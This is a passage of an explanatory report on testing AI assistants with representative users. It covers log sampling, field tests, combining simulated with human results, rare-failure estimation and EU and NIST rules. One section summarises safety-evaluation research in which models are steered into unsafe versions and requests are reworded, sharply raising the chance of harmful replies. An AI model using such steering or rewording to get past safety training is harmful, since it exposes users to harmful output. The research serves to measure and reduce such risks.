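The shop with an earlier assistant can start much more easily because its log contains conversations with real customers. The shop draws conversations at random from January to October and sets aside those from November. It then sorts the sample by topic and by whether the customer gave the necessary details, since both affect how often the assistant fails.

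Removing personal information can change how difficult the test is. If the shop deletes every order number, complete requests become incomplete, and the test becomes harder than real use. The shop can instead replace each number with an invented one and add a matching order to the test database. The invented order should keep the original's complications, such as a split delivery or a misspelled street, or the test becomes too easy.

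Snowglobe can use such a log too. It extracts the kinds of request, the writing styles and how often each occurs, then uses them to guide later simulations. The shop could also replay its conversations through the new model.

The shop can check the test set against November's conversations. Suppose the shop's current assistant fails 9% of 1,000 test cases, while experts who read 1,000 random conversations from November find that 12% went wrong. Because both figures come from samples, the true gap could be as small as 0.3 points or as large as 5.7. Weighting the test cases to match November's mix of requests raises the test failure rate to 10%. The mix therefore explains about one point of the gap, and the other two must come from something else, such as customers who behave differently from those in the test cases or a test database that is still too tidy.

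If the shop now edits its test until the result matches November's 12%, it can no longer use November as an independent check and has to wait for December's figure. A good match also supports using the test only for the old assistant. For any feature that only the new one has, such as booking repairs, the shop is in the same position as the city.

The last step is to keep the test set up to date. OpenAI advises developers to watch their product for new cases and add them to the test set over time. Developers who add only the conversations that went wrong will gradually turn a representative sample into a stress test. They should put those failures in a separate set and refresh the main one with random conversations. They also need to keep some cases unchanged for a while so that they can compare versions of the product.

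### Reaching people whom a sample misses

Quotas can be hard to fill for small groups. If 1% of the shop's customers are blind, the shop would have to contact about 10,000 customers at random to find 100 who are blind, even if everyone replied. A sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a failure rate near 50%, and halving that margin would take 400 people.

Recruiting through organisations that already know the people concerned, such as an association for blind people or a language school, is cheaper. The city could also test at a community centre in the evening, pay for travel and childcare, and let people use their own phones and screen readers. These measures reduce the composition difference, but they can introduce a behaviour difference if the recruits are unusual members of their group. For example, members of an association for blind people may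 be more practised with a screen reader than someone who lost their sight last year. Recruiting from two or three unrelated sources helps, because a large disagreement between their results warns the city that some recruits may be unusual.

Online marketplaces make it easy to recruit several separate groups of testers, but all the groups come from the same marketplace. The people who tested τ-bench's customer-service agent for Zhou and colleagues had an average age of 39, and 44% were women and 34% were not White. The study's three groups of participants gave similar results, which shows that the findings did not depend on one batch of workers. That similarity can't show how people who never sign up for such work would have fared.

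### Field testing

In a field test, people use a system much as they would in ordinary life while the tester records what happens. NIST includes field tests in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. One aim of ARIA, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), is to close gaps in testing that make it hard to generalise from test results to the real world. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses the same tasks in written prompts, red teaming and field tests so that researchers can compare the results.

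In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan journeys, or discuss television series without giving away the plot. Field testers first chatted about any subject they liked. They then received a broad task, such as planning a meal that suited their own diet, and continued until they felt they had what they needed.

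Testers who have a nut allergy don't have to pretend, and they decide for themselves when to mention it, so their behaviour should differ less from real users' behaviour than that of testers following a script. But they still aren't looking for a dinner to cook. The questionnaire asked how likely people were to prepare the recommended meal, and many people who say they will cook something never do.

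NIST (2025) published example results for three of the applications. Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and NIST turned the labels into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

| | Written prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The journey planner looked much safer with written prompts than it did in the field, and the meal planner looked much riskier. This may be partly because there were only five written prompts for journeys, three for television and eight for meals, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The scores also combine somewhat different questions for each kind of test, so the gaps are only a rough guide. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

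Field tests take a lot of work. Besides the testers' time, the pilot needed seven annotators to label 508 conversations. Like any test with recruits, field tests can also fail if the participants differ from the people who will use the product. NIST published a planning manual in September 2026 for organisations that want to run field tests.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few human ones

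A developer who can afford 1,000 simulated conversations but only 100 with people doesn't have to choose between them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. In a test of an assistant, the simulated result is the prediction. The corrected estimate is:

simulated success rate on the large set + (people's success rate − simulated success rate) on the shared tasks

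Suppose the shop's assistant succeeds on 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The shop then runs 100 other tasks with both people and simulated customers. The assistant succeeds on 64% with people and 77% with simulated customers. The simulation overstated success by 13 points on these 100 tasks, so the shop subtracts 13 points from 78% and estimates a 65% success rate with people.

The large set contributes little uncertainty, and most of it comes from the 100 shared tasks. Let D be the human result minus the simulated result on one task, so D is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error, which is roughly half the margin of error, is:

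√(variance of simulated results / 1,000 + variance of D / 100)

If people and simulated customers get different results on 25 of the 100 tasks, the variance of D is 0.25 − 0.13², or about 0.233. The variance of the simulated results is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172, so the standard error is 5.0 points. If they differ on only 13 tasks, the variance of D falls to about 0.113 and the standard error to 3.6 points. The human results alone give an estimate of 64% with a standard error of 4.8 points.

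With 25 disagreements, the thousand simulated conversations made the estimate slightly less precise. The average gap between people and simulation was 13 points in both cases, so whether the simulation helps depends on whether it succeeds and fails on the same tasks as people do, not on the size of that gap. A simulator that always overestimates success by the same amount is very useful because the correction removes its error, while one that has the right average but fails on different tasks than people do adds almost nothing.

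A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids making the estimate worse by giving the simulation less weight when it is less informative. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) applies the idea to simulated people and explains that, when the predictions are uninformative, the method falls back to using the human results alone. It multiplies both simulated averages in the formula by a number, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. For the shop, this gives:

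| Tasks with different results, out of 100 | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 25 | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |
| About 42 (no relation between the two) | 6.5 points | 4.8 points |

The gain is limited. Without the simulated tasks, the shop would need about 177 human conversations instead of 100 to get a standard error of 3.6 points. Running 10,000 simulated tasks instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 3.4 points. Simulating each shared task several times and averaging the results would help more, as long as the shop does the same for the large set, because some disagreements arise only from chance in a single run.

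Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the predictions were made. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared the method with earlier ways of using predictions in place of measurements and confirmed that it kept false alarms at the stated rate. The earlier methods did so only under very strong assumptions.

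The guarantee holds only if the 100 shared tasks are drawn at random from the same pool as the other 1,000. If the shop gives people only the short tasks, the correction will be wrong for the long ones. The method also corrects the simulation only towards the behaviour of whoever did the shared tasks. If they were paid participants, it removes the difference in behaviour caused by the simulator but not the difference caused by role-play. It also doesn't correct a pool with the wrong mix of requests.

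A single average correction is also unlikely to suit everyone, because the simulation that Seshadri and colleagues studied was much more accurate for some groups than for others. The 13 points also apply to only one version of the assistant. The next version may do better with simulated customers but no better with real ones, so the shop has to repeat at least some of the human conversations.

### Sampling rare and severe cases more heavily

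When a fault is rare, most of a random sample is wasted on conversations where it is very unlikely to occur. A developer can instead check more of the risky conversations and then give them less weight in the overall result. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the cases into groups first and then choosing the more suspicious cases within each group. According to the paper, the groups protect the result if the scores used to judge suspicion are unreliable.

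Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations are disputes over refunds. The assistant promises money it shouldn't in 20% of these and in 0.01% of all other conversations, or 0.21% overall. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten disputes and two bad promises. If the shop instead checks 500 disputes and 500 other conversations, it will see about 100 bad promises. To estimate the overall rate, it multiplies the failure rate for disputes by 1% and the rate for other conversations by 99%, then adds the results. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.05 percentage points, a third of what a random sample would give.

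The method depends on knowing where the failures are. There is a 5% chance that the 500 ordinary conversations will include a bad promise, and one would roughly double the shop's estimate, from 0.20% to 0.40%. If ordinary conversations went wrong 0.5% of the time, checking so few of them would make the estimate less precise than one from a random sample. Including plenty of ordinary cases reduces this problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when it searches for the questions that models are most likely to get wrong, so that no single case can carry an enormous weight.

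Graders also make mistakes, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when a fault is rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed cases do. If a grader catches 90% of bad promises and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies, a measured rate of 0.30% implies a true rate of (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.001), or about 0.22%. This correction depends on the shop measuring the false-alarm rate accurately. If experts recheck 1,000 acceptable replies and find one false alarm, the grader's false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.56%, which is more than the measured rate.

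A rare fault can also come from the model instead of the request, because a model may answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most predictable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

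To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity as it writes, which makes harmful replies much more common. They weight each harmful reply from this unsafe version by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is a thousand times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a case.

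The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, both on the harmful requests and on harmless prompts that might draw out flattery or invented facts. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

The researchers then had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but for one rewording the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be of very little use in predicting how a model will answer users who phrase the same request differently.

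This method reduces the chance error for rare replies to given prompts. It doesn't change the composition difference or the behaviour difference, because the prompts still come from a fixed list. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts as a valuable next step. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a shop that rents its model from another company doesn't have. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

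Like the shop's check of refund disputes, the method can't count failures that never appear in the sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) guards against this by making two estimates from the same batch of replies. One uses weights, and the other assumes that the failure rate changes in a regular way as the model becomes less safe. A large gap between them would be a reason to distrust at least one.

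A developer can also try to predict faults that are too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

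These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that using prompts from a beta test can help, but doesn't account for changes over time. Rare-case methods therefore work best after the developer has matched the test prompts to the expected mix of users, because a forecast based on an unrepresentative group applies to that group rather than to the people who will use the system.

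### What a test report should disclose

Readers can't judge how representative a test was from a score and a margin of error. For its pilot, the city might write:

> In March, we invited everyone who came to the housing office with a question about rent to try the assistant, and 38% agreed. Staff showed them how to start but did not suggest what to type. We stopped inviting people from a group once we had reached its quota. We excluded 11 conversations because the connection failed. Two housing officers judged each of the remaining 400 conversations and disagreed on 6%. We estimated each group's share of future use from telephone records, which leave out people who never call.

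This shows how people entered the sample, what they were told and whom the city may have missed. The 38% figure matters because the tenants who refused may have differed from those who took part. The city should also publish the results for each group, as in the table above, so that others can apply their own weights. For example, a neighbouring city where 40% of enquiries are in other languages could estimate that the assistant would fail about 14.7% of the time there, if its tenants behave similarly.

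A report of a test with simulated users also needs details such as which model played the users, what instructions it received, and whether anyone compared the results with those from real people. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) proposes tying every estimate to the comparison that produced it and to the unit counted, such as a person or a conversation. It also applies the margin of error only within the simulation. A margin of 2 points on a simulated score means that another batch of similar simulations would probably give a similar score, but the score with customers could be very different.

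Disclosure doesn't reduce either part of the error. It takes little effort, although results for very small groups can reveal who took part, and companies may not want competitors to know how they test. It fails when the description is too vague to calculate a weight from, such as "We tested with a diverse group of users."

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act has rules on test data for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Data for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the system is meant to be used. For a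 hiring tool, those people include the applicants it assesses, even if only recruiters type into it.

The article also requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, as far as its purpose requires. A test with unusually patient participants might not meet this requirement, even if their ages and languages matched those of the intended users. Developers must identify gaps in their data and how to fill them, and may combine several data sets to meet the standard. If a high-risk system doesn't involve training a model, the rules apply only to its test data.

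Article 10 does not define "sufficiently" with a number, and technical standards that might explain it are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The high-risk rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

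These rules would probably not cover the city's assistant if it only explained how to apply for help, but would if it assessed who was entitled to help. Even if they did, the city could test the assistant on the public before release under *Article 60*, which requires a plan stating the places, people and period the test will cover. The first step of the procedure includes much the same details.

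Checking whether a test includes enough people of a given ethnicity or with a given illness requires sensitive data, which European law normally restricts. *Article 4a* allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to other AI systems, so it could also cover the shop.

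The first version of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is more direct about test populations than the European law. It recommends that evaluations involving human subjects be representative of the relevant population, that developers measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, and that they document how far their results apply beyond the conditions of development. Like Article 10, it sets no threshold for representativeness.

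In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for planning such tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Organisations using it start from their own goals and then choose tests that produce the measurements they need. The public could comment on the draft until 6 October.
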